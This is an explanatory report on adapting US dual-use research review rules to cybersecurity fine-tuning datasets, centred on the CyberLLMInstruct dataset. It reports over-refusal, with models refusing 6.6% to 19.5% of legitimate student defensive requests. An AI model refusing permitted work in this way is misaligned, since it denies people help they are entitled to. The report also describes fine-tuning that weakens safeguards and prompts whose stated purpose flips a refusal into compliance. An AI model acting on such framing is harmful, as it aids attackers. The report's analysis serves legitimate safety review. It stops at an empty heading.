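# Applying dual-use research review to cyber-security fine-tuning datasets: what screening for intent and benefit can and cannot catch

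## The life-sciences review rules and the security datasets they might be applied to

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a life-sciences term for research done for legitimate reasons whose results someone could turn, with little or no modification, into a serious threat. The usual example is an experiment that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily, which may teach something useful to both vaccine developers and a person who wants to start an outbreak. Since 2012 the United States government has had rules for reviewing such research when it provides the funding. Those rules have grown into a series of steps, from the researcher's own first judgement to the funder's decision.

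Computer security has a similar problem with text. Security teams train language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to help defend networks, using malware descriptions, sample phishing emails and write-ups of exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws). A passage that teaches a defender's model how ransomware spreads can read much like a page from an attacker's manual. Someone has to decide whether a team may compile, train on and release such text, but no US rule on dual-use research covers that decision.

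*Same Request, Different Outcome*, by the AI-security company Irregular, describes two prompts that ask for identical actions. Three leading language models refused the first and complied with the second, only because the stated purpose differed. An attacker can state any purpose, and banning the whole topic would shut out defenders too. Irregular's example concerns requests to a finished model, but people who vet training text can face the same difficulty even when they read closely, because a record's technical content may be the same regardless of who wrote it or why.

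### Fine-tuning, and why defenders want attack material

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of general text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, specialised dataset. The model has already learned grammar, general knowledge and usually some programming, so a fairly small amount of new text can change how it behaves on a particular kind of task.

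Most security fine-tuning datasets consist of instruction-response pairs. The instruction is a request, such as explaining how a phishing email persuades people to open an attachment, and the response is the answer the dataset's makers want a model to give. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that response more probable. After training on thousands of pairs, the model tends to answer requests that are not in the dataset in the same manner.

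Defenders have practical reasons for putting attack material into these pairs. Security analysts spend much of their day studying attacks. They decide whether an email is a lure, work out what a piece of malware does, and judge whether a newly published flaw matters to their company's systems. A model trained only on defensive advice has seen few examples of this work. There is some evidence that specialised data helps. *CyberPal.AI* (Levi, 2025) reported an average improvement of up to 24% over baseline models after training on security instructions that experts had helped to design. That figure comes from tests that matched the training; on public security benchmarks the gain was up to 10%. Neither figure isolates the contribution of attack material, so they support using security data in general more than using attack material in particular.

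Other teams want hostile text so they can test how training on it changes a model. That was a large part of the motive for three researchers at the University of Kent who studied pseudo-malicious data, meaning training text that resembles attack material but that someone compiled for defence, testing or teaching. *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) includes a diagram of the dual-use problem, in which a person with pseudo-malicious data and an openly available model can reach two outcomes. If that person trains the model without any safety measures, the result can generate malware, write phishing campaigns and automate attacks. With safety measures, the same data and model yield a tool for finding vulnerabilities or teaching students. The diagram is an argument rather than a finding, but it places the decisive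 choice after the dataset already exists, where a reviewer of the dataset cannot see it.

### CyberLLMInstruct

The Kent team's dataset is a good test case because it is public, its makers documented how they built it, and it contains the sort of text that worries people. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025), a paper for a workshop on AI and security, describes 54,928 instruction-response pairs in eight categories. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the work.

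| Category | What it concerns | Share | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Ransomware, Trojans, spyware, worms | 35% | 19,224 |
| Social engineering and phishing | Manipulating people into giving up information | 25% | 13,732 |
| Denial of service | Overloading a system until it stops working | 10% | 5,493 |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepting traffic between two parties | 10% | 5,493 |
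| Zero-day exploits | Flaws for which no patch exists yet | 8% | 4,394 |
| Password attacks | Weak or stolen credentials | 6% | 3,296 |
| Internet of Things | Attacks on connected devices | 3% | 1,648 |
| Injection | Slipping commands into a database or program through its input | 3% | 1,648 |

The team took its categories from an IBM report on threats in 2024, in which malware was involved in 43% of incidents worldwide. It included more records on common attacks and fewer on those, such as zero-day exploits, for which it could find little structured public data. The counts match the round percentages to within one record, which suggests the team either set the shares in advance and collected records to meet them, or calculated the counts from the percentages. Records collected without target shares would be unlikely to match round percentages so closely.

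The team built the dataset in eight stages. It first gathered technical standards, research papers, industry reports, entries from the CVE database (a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities) and exercises from capture-the-flag contests, in which players practise breaking into systems legally. An early account of the work also lists phishing campaigns, malware code and known exploits. In the second stage, the paper's first author inspected the material by hand and removed anything unrelated to security. The team then put the rest into instruction and response columns. In the fourth stage, it sorted the records into the eight categories, partly by hand and partly with two commercial language models.

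In the fifth stage, the first author alone manually reviewed random samples for technical accuracy, relevance and educational value, spending more time on the larger categories. The team acknowledged that the unread records might be somewhat less accurate. In the sixth stage, called "security alignment", the team added adversarial prompts and ideas from red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses) so that the malicious examples would test a model's safeguards to their limits. This purpose was close to the opposite of the safety filtering that the name suggests. In the seventh stage, the team used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to polish the wording of both benign and malicious records, then checked another random subset by hand. The eighth stage was packaging.

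These are reasonable steps for making a dataset accurate and useful, but as the team describes them, none involved checking how a hostile reader could use the records. The team did discuss misuse in a separate part of the paper about trained models, where it also found that fine-tuning on the dataset raised scores on a security test but badly weakened the models' resistance to attack. A life-sciences reviewer would expect the team to consider misuse of the data, as well as of the models, before release.

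### Two descriptions of the same dataset

It is hard to tell how malicious the contents of ElZemity's *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) are, because the team changed its description of the dataset during 2025. The paper's first two versions, dated 12 March and 5 April, have the subtitle "A New Dataset for Analysing Safety of Fine-Tuned LLMs Using Cyber Security Data". In them, the team wrote that the dataset "intentionally includes directly malicious content" alongside benign discussion, and listed attack simulations, malware demonstrations, evasion techniques and "examples of harmful code segments". The team also compared the dataset with five earlier security datasets and presented the malicious content as a distinguishing feature.

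In the new subtitle of the published version, ElZemity and colleagues call the set "pseudo-malicious". In the abstract, they mention "malware analysis" and "phishing simulations" and list contest exercises, academic papers, industry reports and CVE databases as sources. They do not list malware code or phishing campaigns, though they may have left some sources out of a short abstract. In the September 2025 version of the companion paper on safety risks, they define pseudo-malicious data as instructions and descriptions of malicious actions "without actual harmful code". They write that the set instead contains step-by-step descriptions and pseudo-code, an outline of a program that a person can follow but a computer cannot run.

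The dataset has been described both as containing harmful code segments and as containing no actual harmful code, and these descriptions cannot both be accurate for the same files. The total is 54,928 in every account, and the companion paper repeats the original category shares. The most likely explanation is that the team changed its description and left the records alone. The matching totals do not prove this, since someone could replace working code with pseudo-code inside a record without changing the count. A reviewer would have to open the files and would be unwise to rely on the title of either version.

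Whether a dataset contains working code or pseudo-code matters to a dual-use review, because the definition of DURC depends on how much work lies between the research result and the harm. Working code needs little modification before someone can misuse it. Pseudo-code needs more, but a language model can often turn a clear outline into a working program, so the difference is smaller than it was when a person had to do all the programming.

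Whether other models refuse to process a record is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. For the companion paper, ElZemity and colleagues wanted to reword every record to include warnings, legal boundaries and an explanation of defensive uses. They report that many commercial models refused to process the data on safety grounds, although the purpose was to make it safer. They settled on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, partly because they could run it on their own machines and it had fewer safeguards. Yet GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had earlier helped to polish records in the same dataset. The two experiences do not contradict each other, because the requests and some of the models were different.

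### How the life-sciences rules developed

After the anthrax mailings of 2001, Congress tightened control over who could hold dangerous pathogens and how laboratories handled them, but it did not restrict the publication of research results. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes what followed. In 2004 a committee of scientists published a report now called the Fink report, after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005 on the report's recommendation. The board found "dual use" too broad to be workable, since much ordinary biology could serve good or bad ends. In 2007 it introduced the narrower category of dual-use research *of concern* to make the point that only a small set of experiments should raise serious issues.

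A dispute over influenza research turned the category into policy. In December 2011 the board reviewed two papers on modified H5N1 bird flu and unanimously advised against publication unless the authors cut parts of their methods. It also wanted a way for researchers with a legitimate need to see the missing parts. The advice caused intense controversy, and it emerged that the government had no power to make the authors withhold anything. In March 2012, after receiving more information, the board backed publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and by 12 to 6 for the other.

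The government announced its first DURC policy at the same time. That 2012 policy set out what federal funders had to do, and a second policy in 2014 added duties for universities and other research institutions. Both applied to a short list of 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a guide from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The 2012 policy let funders ask researchers to leave out sensitive details voluntarily. According to the National Academies, no agency had reported using that option by June 2017. In January 2017, after a pause in payments for some influenza and coronavirus experiments, the White House added separate guidance on reviewing research with enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding it.

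The United States Government (2024) merged these three documents into one policy in May 2024, and that policy contains the fullest definition of DURC. It covers life-sciences research from which experts can reasonably anticipate, given what they know at the time, results that someone could misuse to pose a significant threat after changing them little or not at all. Those results may be knowledge or information as well as products or technologies. The threat may be to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, materiel or national security. An outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. It need not be certain or even the most likely outcome, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

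This definition is tempting to borrow for security data for two reasons. It covers knowledge and information as well as physical products, so a text can qualify. It also depends on what others could do with the results, regardless of what the researcher intended.

The 2024 policy had an effective date of 6 May 2025, but one day earlier Executive Order 14292 directed federal agencies to revise or replace it, as ASPR notes. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, which broadly means making a biological agent more harmful. On 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced the 2024 policy with the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which has no DURC category. The new policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-sciences research involving foreign countries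 or institutions of concern, and it sends borderline gain-of-function projects to a new federal panel.

The new system is taking time to put into practice. On 28 July 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, told institutions that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

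Strictly speaking, "DURC review" therefore refers to a procedure the government has replaced. It is still the more natural model for security data, because reviewers had to weigh benefits against risks, and most security datasets plausibly have both.

### The steps of a review

Under the 2024 policy, a review ran in roughly this order:

1. **Self-assessment.** The principal investigator, the senior researcher on the project, judged whether the work might fall under the policy and notified the funder.
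2. **Institutional review entity.** A committee of at least five people, which the research institution appointed, checked that judgement and decided whether the work met the definition.
3. **Risk-benefit assessment.** The committee and the researcher set out the harm that could follow from the work and the good it could do.
4. **Risk mitigation plan.** They drafted the conditions under which the researcher could carry out the work and share its results.
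5. **Funder's decision.** The federal agency decided whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks, and the experiments in question could not begin until it had approved the plan.

The 2026 policy keeps most of this sequence and moves some of it earlier. Researchers must now attest in writing to their own assessment before applying for funding. If the work might qualify, the researcher and the committee complete a first risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. They prepare the full assessment and the mitigation plan only if an agency is considering the proposal for funding. The independent third-party review body, a single panel for the federal government, then examines both documents and makes a recommendation to the agency. An institution can lose its federal funding for breaches of the policy.

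The purpose of the mitigation plan has also changed. Under the 2024 policy, it set the terms on which risky work could go ahead, but under the 2026 policy it must show how the researcher will keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. Anyone who borrows the procedure for security data has to choose between these versions. Under the older one, a team could argue that a dataset full of phishing examples is worth its risks. Using the newer one first requires defining which datasets nobody should make.

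None of these rules covers cyber security, because every version applies only to the life sciences, which the 2024 and 2026 policies define as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products. The 2024 policy comes closest in its voluntary guidance on computational work, though the concern is still biological. It encouraged institutions to review such work, including work with AI, if it could directly enable the design of a pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent, and to think about how to share the related datasets. The 2026 policy excludes purely computational research from its prohibition unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It mentions cyber security as a safeguard that a laboratory might adopt and as a field that the federal panel must include, in both cases to make biological research safer.

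The US rules would not cover CyberLLMInstruct even if it dealt with biological viruses, because British public money paid for it and the policies apply to research with American funding. A university that reviewed such a dataset this way would be doing so voluntarily. It would also need different reviewers, because the 2026 policy calls for committee members with expertise in the life sciences, and few of them could judge whether a malware description gives an attacker anything new.

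## Which projects come under review

Most research never reaches a dual-use review committee, because the researcher compares it with a definition, finds no match and carries on. The 2024 policy identified much of the research that needed review by naming dangerous organisms, while the 2026 policy relies on a description of dangerous results. Anyone who adapts the rules for security data faces a similar choice between screening records by topic and screening them by what a model could do after training on them. A record's topic is usually easy to see, but its effect on the model has to be predicted.

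### The three conditions in the 2024 policy

The 2024 policy had two tiers. Category 1 was DURC. Category 2 was a smaller group of experiments that could create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, meaning one that researchers have made better at spreading, causing disease or getting past immunity. Security data has more in common with Category 1, where the main worry is that someone will misuse what the researchers learn. Research fell into Category 1, as the United States Government defined it, only if it met all three of these conditions:

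1. It involved an organism or toxin on a list.
2. It had produced one of nine listed outcomes, or experts could reasonably anticipate that it would.
3. The institution or the funder judged that it met the definition of DURC.

The list included everything on the federal "select agent" lists, such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin, and all of NIH's Risk Group 4, which contains pathogens that cause serious, usually untreatable disease. It also included most of Risk Group 3, for which a treatment or vaccine may exist. The United States Government (2024) published a checklist of these organisms in the implementation guidance that accompanied the policy. A researcher whose organism was not on the checklist had no duty to notify anyone, unless the work might create a pandemic pathogen.

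The researcher assessed the first two conditions and the committee assessed the third. Under the guidance, the committee considered how someone could misuse the results, how much skill and equipment that would take, and how bad the consequences could be. It also considered novelty. Research that "consolidates information in novel ways" could be of more concern than information already in wide circulation. This point applies well to security datasets, whose makers often gather material that others have already published.

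In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, researchers plan to make strains of the plague bacterium in which one gene is more active, because they think the gene helps form a sticky film in the gut of fleas. They expect these strains to spread more easily to rodents. The bacterium is on the list of organisms and greater transmissibility is on the list of outcomes, so the researchers refer the project to the committee, which has to decide whether it is DURC.

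In another case, a researcher wants to grow adenovirus in rising doses of an experimental drug to see which mutations help it survive. Resistance to treatment is one of the nine outcomes, but adenovirus is not a listed organism, so the study falls outside the policy. The researcher consults the committee anyway, and it finds no need for extra precautions because resistance to this drug would not undermine any approved treatment. The exclusion does no harm here, but the policy would also exclude a riskier experiment on the same virus. The policy's drafters knew about this weakness and encouraged researchers to watch for DURC risks in work with unlisted organisms.

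### What counts as "reasonably anticipated"

The second condition requires experts to forecast a "non-trivial" likelihood of the outcome. The United States Government explained this term with an example about pandemic influenza. Suppose experts think an experiment will most likely weaken the virus but could make it more transmissible. The study should still go to review, under Category 2 because of the pandemic risk. An accidental release of a more transmissible virus would be bad enough that even a modest chance of creating one matters.

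The guidance also limits how much a reviewer should speculate. Almost any experiment might produce a freak mutation that goes against all earlier evidence, and that possibility alone does not trigger review. If one does appear, the researcher has to stop and report it.

The guidance makes clear that a "non-trivial" likelihood can be below 50%, but it does not give a minimum. In *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment filed before the government had finished the policy, the think tank Institute for Progress asked for a questionnaire to guide researchers and for numerical thresholds where possible. It suggested that NIH might employ a team of forecasters to estimate the probabilities. The final guidance contains questions and worked examples, but estimating the likelihood remains a matter of judgement. A security team could replace some of that judgement with measurement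 by training a model on part of the data and testing it.

Under the guidance, a research hypothesis also counts as an expectation. If a team tests whether a mutation helps a virus spread, greater spread is among the results it anticipates. By the same reasoning, a security team anticipates that a dataset will make models better at finding software flaws if it has told its funder so in writing.

### The 2026 policy: outcomes without a list

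The United States Government's 2026 policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes. A project counts if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of them and could do serious harm to society. The policy has no list of organisms, so any microorganism or biological toxin may qualify if it can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment.

The table pairs those outcomes with the nine from Category 1 of the 2024 policy. The right-hand column is an analogy for security and has no official standing.

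| 2024 policy, nine outcomes | 2026 policy, seven outcomes | A security equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Greater virulence; greater toxicity or a new toxin | More harmful consequences, including from "mirror" organisms | An attack does more damage |
| Greater transmissibility; greater stability or ease of dissemination | Greater stability, transmissibility or ease of dissemination | Malware spreads further or survives a clean-up |
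| A change in which hosts or tissues it infects | The same | An attack works on systems it could not affect before |
| Harder to detect; more resistant to drugs or vaccines | More resistant to useful treatments, or harder to detect | Malware or phishing gets past scanners and filters |
| Existing immunity stops working | A useful immune response or immunisation stops working | An attack gets around a patch |
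| A host population becomes more susceptible | The same | An attack weakens a target's defences first |
| None in Category 1 (Category 2 covered extinct pandemic pathogens) | An eradicated or extinct agent returns | Someone revives an attack that patches had ended |

Most of the old outcomes survive in some form, but the wording around them has changed more. "Seeks" covers projects that aim for an outcome, even if the experiment will probably fail. "Achieves" covers results that nobody expected. "Substantial risk" covers projects that might produce the outcome without aiming for it, though the policy does not define "substantial". The federal government will not fund research that meets any of these descriptions.

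A separate, lower category of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes. An agency may fund this work after the independent third-party review body has examined it. The policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", including the non-trivial likelihood and the exclusion of highly unlikely results. The old threshold therefore seems to be the entry point to the lower category, and the ban starts somewhere above it. The influenza experiment would probably count as "potential" research. Whether it was banned outright would depend on whether someone judged the risk substantial.

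Even scientists who favour tighter control have found the policy hard to interpret. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has argued for stricter rules, said the ways of applying it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news listing from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down all the work in them would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The policy left much of its practical meaning to funding agencies, which were given 120 days to write their own review standards.

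Research that a list exempts can be paused once the list is gone, as happened with tuberculosis. The 2024 policy specifically exempted the tuberculosis bacterium from its list. The government explained that it made exemptions of this kind because other safeguards, such as several classes of effective drugs, generally kept the risk down. The pause under the May 2025 executive order then fell heavily on tuberculosis research, and the 2026 policy largely repeats that order's language. A Chinese news article on the dispute over the policy, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

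Some of this was probably over-flagging. But an experiment that makes tuberculosis resistant to drugs would remove one of the safeguards that justified the exemption. To distinguish that experiment from a harmless one on the same bacterium, reviewers have to consider outcomes, because a list of organisms covers either both experiments or neither. Reviewing by outcome may, however, stop a good deal of ordinary research while reviewers decide which experiments are harmless.

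### Research done only on computers

A security dataset is text on a computer, so anyone who applied either policy to it literally would have to treat it as computational research. The 2024 policy left such research to voluntary review. Its guidance gave the example of software that predicts which genetic changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent or better at escaping antibodies. It suggested that researchers assess such a tool using the usual DURC questions, then consider whether to publish all of it, part of it or none. The Institute for Progress had wanted the policy to name the kinds of tools that should face limits on public access, but the government kept review voluntary.

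The 2026 policy exempts designing a new biological agent on a computer, except where foreign entities of concern are involved, but the rules apply in full once a proposal includes plans to make the organism. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* described the approach as overseeing AI without banning its use in hazardous biology.

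Yet the same policy includes an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, among the consequences that can make research dangerous. It also directs researchers to consider "informational" risks when they assess their own projects. This seems to conflict with the freedom it gives to computational work, since a computer design for a dangerous virus is information too. We can reconcile the two by reading the information hazard as one kind of harm that an experiment with a real organism might cause. A document could then add to the case against an experiment but could not bring a project under the ban by itself.

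Exempting computational work makes some sense in biology, because a person with a design still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to make an organism. Software has no comparable barrier, since a working exploit written by a model is already the tool. A security version of the rules would have to drop the exemption completely, because otherwise every dataset the rules were meant to screen would be exempt.

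### An earlier attempt to apply the categories to AI

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), of the French research centre CEA-Saclay, argued in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that nothing in the definition of dual-use research of concern (DURC) restricts it to biology. They took the seven categories of experiment that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity adopted in 2007 and wrote a version of each for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

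Some of their translations are close to the originals. Research that makes a pathogen more harmful is translated as AI that strengthens cyberattacks or produces more persuasive disinformation. Other translations are looser. Disrupting immunity corresponds to the tendency of language models to develop faster than tools for checking or watermarking their output. Altering a pathogen's host range corresponds to a fall in cost that lets more people carry out attacks, although hosts in biology are the victims, not the attackers.

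Grinbaum and Adomaitis concluded that research on language models and generative AI can count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). The label may help raise awareness, and they put considerable weight on its symbolic value. But it does not work well as a test of which projects to review, because their descriptions apply to the technology in general and a reviewer could not use them to separate a harmless project from a worrying one. Applying the label to a whole field of computing brings back the breadth that the biosecurity board had tried to remove with the words "of concern".

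They also acknowledged that review could discourage researchers from sharing models and data, and could burden less established teams most. They criticised guidelines in biology that had told scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard that working researchers could hardly apply. The 2024 policy avoids this problem by excluding highly unlikely outcomes. Companies fund most large language models, so a government cannot control them through research grants. And because a general-purpose model has no single intended use, its benefits are hard to weigh against its risks.

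They do recommend that developers evaluate training data and use high-quality data, but their reasons were bias and unreliable content. A collection of accurate, well-written exploits would do well on both counts. The US policies issued since then cover only the life sciences, so a security team that wants a scope test still has to build one.

### Building the tests for security data

The simplest security equivalent of the 2024 list is a list of topics. If it had two entries, malware and unpatched flaws, it would cover the malware and zero-day categories of CyberLLMInstruct, the Kent team's dataset, which is sorted by topic. Those categories contain 23,618 records, 43% of the dataset, and a reviewer could flag them all without opening one. Each of the dataset's eight categories is a kind of attack or a target for attacks, and if the list included all eight, the reviewer would flag every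 record.

Topics also go out of date faster than most lists of organisms. A flaw stops being unpatched the day the software's maker issues a fix. Since the Kent team relied heavily on public sources, many records in its zero-day category probably describe flaws that have since been fixed. In biology, the United States Government's guidance similarly treats the original strain of the COVID-19 virus as having pandemic potential in early 2020, when people had little or no immunity, but not in May 2024, after vaccines and infections had changed that. A patch also reduces the danger from a flaw, although some people never install it, just as some never get vaccinated.

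For the outcome test, the table of equivalents can be reduced to two outcomes, a model that is better at exploiting flaws or one that is better at hiding an attack. A security review also needs a third, a model that is better at finding flaws, which neither policy lists directly. The closest match is the instruction in the 2024 guidance for committees to consider whether a study exposes weaknesses in existing medical defences.

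Finding flaws is also the hardest listed outcome to review, because defenders want models that can do it so that they can repair software before an attacker gets in. Under a test copied from the 2026 policy, a dataset built for that purpose "seeks" a listed outcome and could be banned if the possible harm was serious enough. Neither a list of topics nor a list of outcomes can settle whether the team's intent should count in its favour.

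### Four records, two tests

The comparison below uses typical examples of different kinds of record to make the differences clearer. The results are judgements, because no security body has run this comparison as an experiment.

| Kind of record | Topic list (malware, unpatched flaws) | Outcome list (finds, exploits or hides better) |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis report | Flagged | Usually not flagged |
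| Phishing email labelled for a detector | Not flagged | Depends on whether someone could reverse the pair |
| Write-up of a patched flaw | Not flagged | Probably flagged |
| Working exploit for an unpatched flaw | Flagged | Flagged |

A **malware analysis report** explains what a malicious program does and how to recognise it. The topic list flags these reports for their subject, although analysts write them mainly for defenders. Most would pass the outcome test, because a summary of a program's behaviour and the traces it leaves does little to help a model write better malware. A report that explained in detail why security software had missed the program would not pass, because a model might learn from it how to hide attacks. The topic list flags both kinds of report, so it over-flags the ordinary ones.

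The **phishing email** is paired with a label, and the model learns to read the email and answer "phishing". Phishing is not on the short list of topics, so the record passes that test. It may also pass the outcome test if the reviewer considers only the planned use, because a better detector helps defenders. But anyone with the file can make a very minor modification, swapping the two columns with a few lines of code, and train a model to write phishing emails when given the label. The outcome test catches the record only if the reviewer thinks of this, and even then the committee would have to decide whether more phishing emails amounted to a significant threat.

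The topic list misses a **write-up of a patched flaw** because the flaw has a fix, even though many organisations install fixes late and the same kind of mistake often turns up in other software. The outcome test would probably flag a large collection of these write-ups, since experts could reasonably anticipate that a model trained on it would get better at finding flaws. But the test would also flag a great deal of standard teaching material, so a reviewer would need something like the 2024 policy's third condition to judge which collections add a serious risk.

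The **working exploit for an unpatched flaw** is the easy case, because both tests flag it if the reviewer can tell that no patch exists. It is also dangerous before any training, because a reader can copy and use it. An outcome test for security should therefore cover what a person could do with the text as well as what a model could learn from it.

The 2024 policy required both a listed organism and a listed outcome. If a security reviewer also required both a listed topic and a listed outcome, only the working exploit among these four records would be certain to reach a committee. The phishing email and the patched flaw would be excluded because their topics aren't listed, whatever a model might learn from them. A 2026-style outcome test would catch the patched flaw and perhaps the phishing email, but it would also create more false alarms and more work for experts. A topic list is still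 useful alongside it as a quick way to decide which records an expert should read first.

The outcome test also has a weakness if reviewers apply it to one record at a time. A single record will hardly change what a model can do, so each of several thousand could pass even if together they made the model noticeably better at finding flaws. Reviewers avoid this problem under the life-sciences rules because they assess the whole project. A security reviewer would have to forecast the effect of the complete dataset, then check individual records for anything dangerous by itself, such as a working exploit.

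## What a reviewer can learn about intent

Under the 2024 policy, dual-use reviewers largely took the researcher's good faith for granted. The United States Government defined dual-use research as research "conducted for legitimate purposes" whose results can serve good or harmful ends, so a project with a hostile purpose did not fit the definition. The committee assessed what other people could do with honest research and left a scientist who wanted to start an outbreak to the police.

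In the bird flu dispute of 2011, for example, the biosecurity board advised two teams to cut parts of the methods from their papers. That advice would have made sense even if every member had trusted the authors completely, because readers could have misused the methods.

Security teams may find this strange, because in their field permission often decides whether an act is a crime. A penetration tester, who attacks a system with its owner's consent, may run the same program as a thief. People with that background would naturally ask about intent first, and a security version of the review would probably give it more weight than the biology rules do.

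### Where intent enters the biology rules

The word "seeks" in the 2026 policy's ban does not distinguish good motives from bad ones, because a researcher can seek a dangerous outcome for any reason. A vaccine developer who breeds a vaccine-resistant virus to prepare a better vaccine seeks that outcome as much as a terrorist would. A good motive may help a little, because the United States Government, in a footnote to its definition of banned research, tells reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm.

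A security reviewer could learn a good deal about this narrower kind of intent. Teams usually state their technical aims in funding applications, and their choice of tests is further evidence. If a team plans to measure how often its model's malware gets past antivirus software, the reviewer knows what the team is trying to produce, even without knowing why.

The 2026 policy also bars federal funding for life-sciences research in a "country of concern", and for research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries are responsible for the lists. A funding agency checks the names and affiliations of a project's key personnel and does not need to judge anyone's motives itself.

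Lists like these are quick to use, but they exclude honest scientists at listed institutions and let through dishonest ones at unlisted institutions. The part of the rule on individuals and institutions is also limited to research outside the United States.

Background checks come from the separate rules on select agents, which the 2026 policy leaves in force. Before someone may handle one of these agents, the FBI checks their record for disqualifying facts, such as a conviction for a serious crime. Because the check concerns the past, someone with a clean record who plans to cause harm would pass.

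### Whose intent?

For a reviewer, the "intent" behind a security fine-tuning dataset could mean the compiler's reasons for collecting the text, a later user's plans for it, or the purpose stated in the text. These can differ within a single record.

The dataset compiler's intent is the easiest to investigate. The reviewer can read the funding application, interview the team and check whether the records suit the stated project. For example, the Kent team that made CyberLLMInstruct published its reasons and its method, and both are consistent with a study of model safety. The reviewer cannot learn from this evidence what a stranger will do with the files.

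The later user may not exist yet when the review takes place. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, illustrates how far users' purposes can diverge. One person may want a model to improve the wording of a phishing email, while another wants help writing a reply that wastes a scammer's time. A dataset of phishing emails could help train a model for either task.

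A purpose written inside a record is the least reliable evidence of the three. An instruction might begin "For an authorised penetration test", but the compiler, the author of the original source or a language model could have added those words even if no such test took place. The original writer's purpose can also be the opposite of the compiler's. For example, a defender may include a phishing email that a criminal wrote to steal passwords, so that a model learns to recognise it. A stated purpose can affect how a model behaves after training, but it is not evidence of who will use the model.

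Confusing these kinds of intent leads to predictable mistakes. A reviewer might see "for educational purposes only" throughout a dataset and credit its compiler with caution, when the phrase came with the source material. Or a reviewer might trust a sincere team with good reason, then approve a public release as if that team would be the only user. The definition of DURC depends mainly on what later users could do, and a reviewer can learn least about their intent.

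### Student defenders and refused requests

Language models already have to distinguish defenders from attackers when they answer or refuse requests, and their mistakes offer some evidence about automated screening. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They treated every request as legitimate because it came from an approved competition, so they counted every refusal as a mistake.

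Of the three models studied, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 6.6%. The researchers then compared requests that contained attack vocabulary (any of 11 words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell") with those that did not. They also compared requests with and without a statement of authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side).

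| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With attack vocabulary and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With attack vocabulary but no statement of authorisation | 28.7% |

Students who said they had permission got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such claims with attackers posing as security researchers. Refusals also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (making its settings more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none of those about analysing logs.

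Campbell and colleagues also rewrote requests to remove the statements of authorisation, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the task stays roughly the same, but the rewriting could change other things. In their example, a student wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train "cyber athletes" for a competition try-out. The rewritten request still gave an innocent reason, mentioning a "cybersecurity challenge" and a wish to improve "our skills", and Llama answered it. The researchers do not describe sending the original requests a second time, so some of the fall may be chance variation in the models' answers.

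The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack vocabulary, and that only about ten of those also contained a statement of authorisation. The 50% figure therefore rests on about five refusals. Roughly 255 of the 291 refusals were for requests with none of the 11 attack words, so a simple filter for those words cannot explain most of the refusals.

Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which requests models would refuse. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning resembled that of harmful ones, which is a hard problem for defenders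 because their work does resemble attacks.

### How far to trust the result

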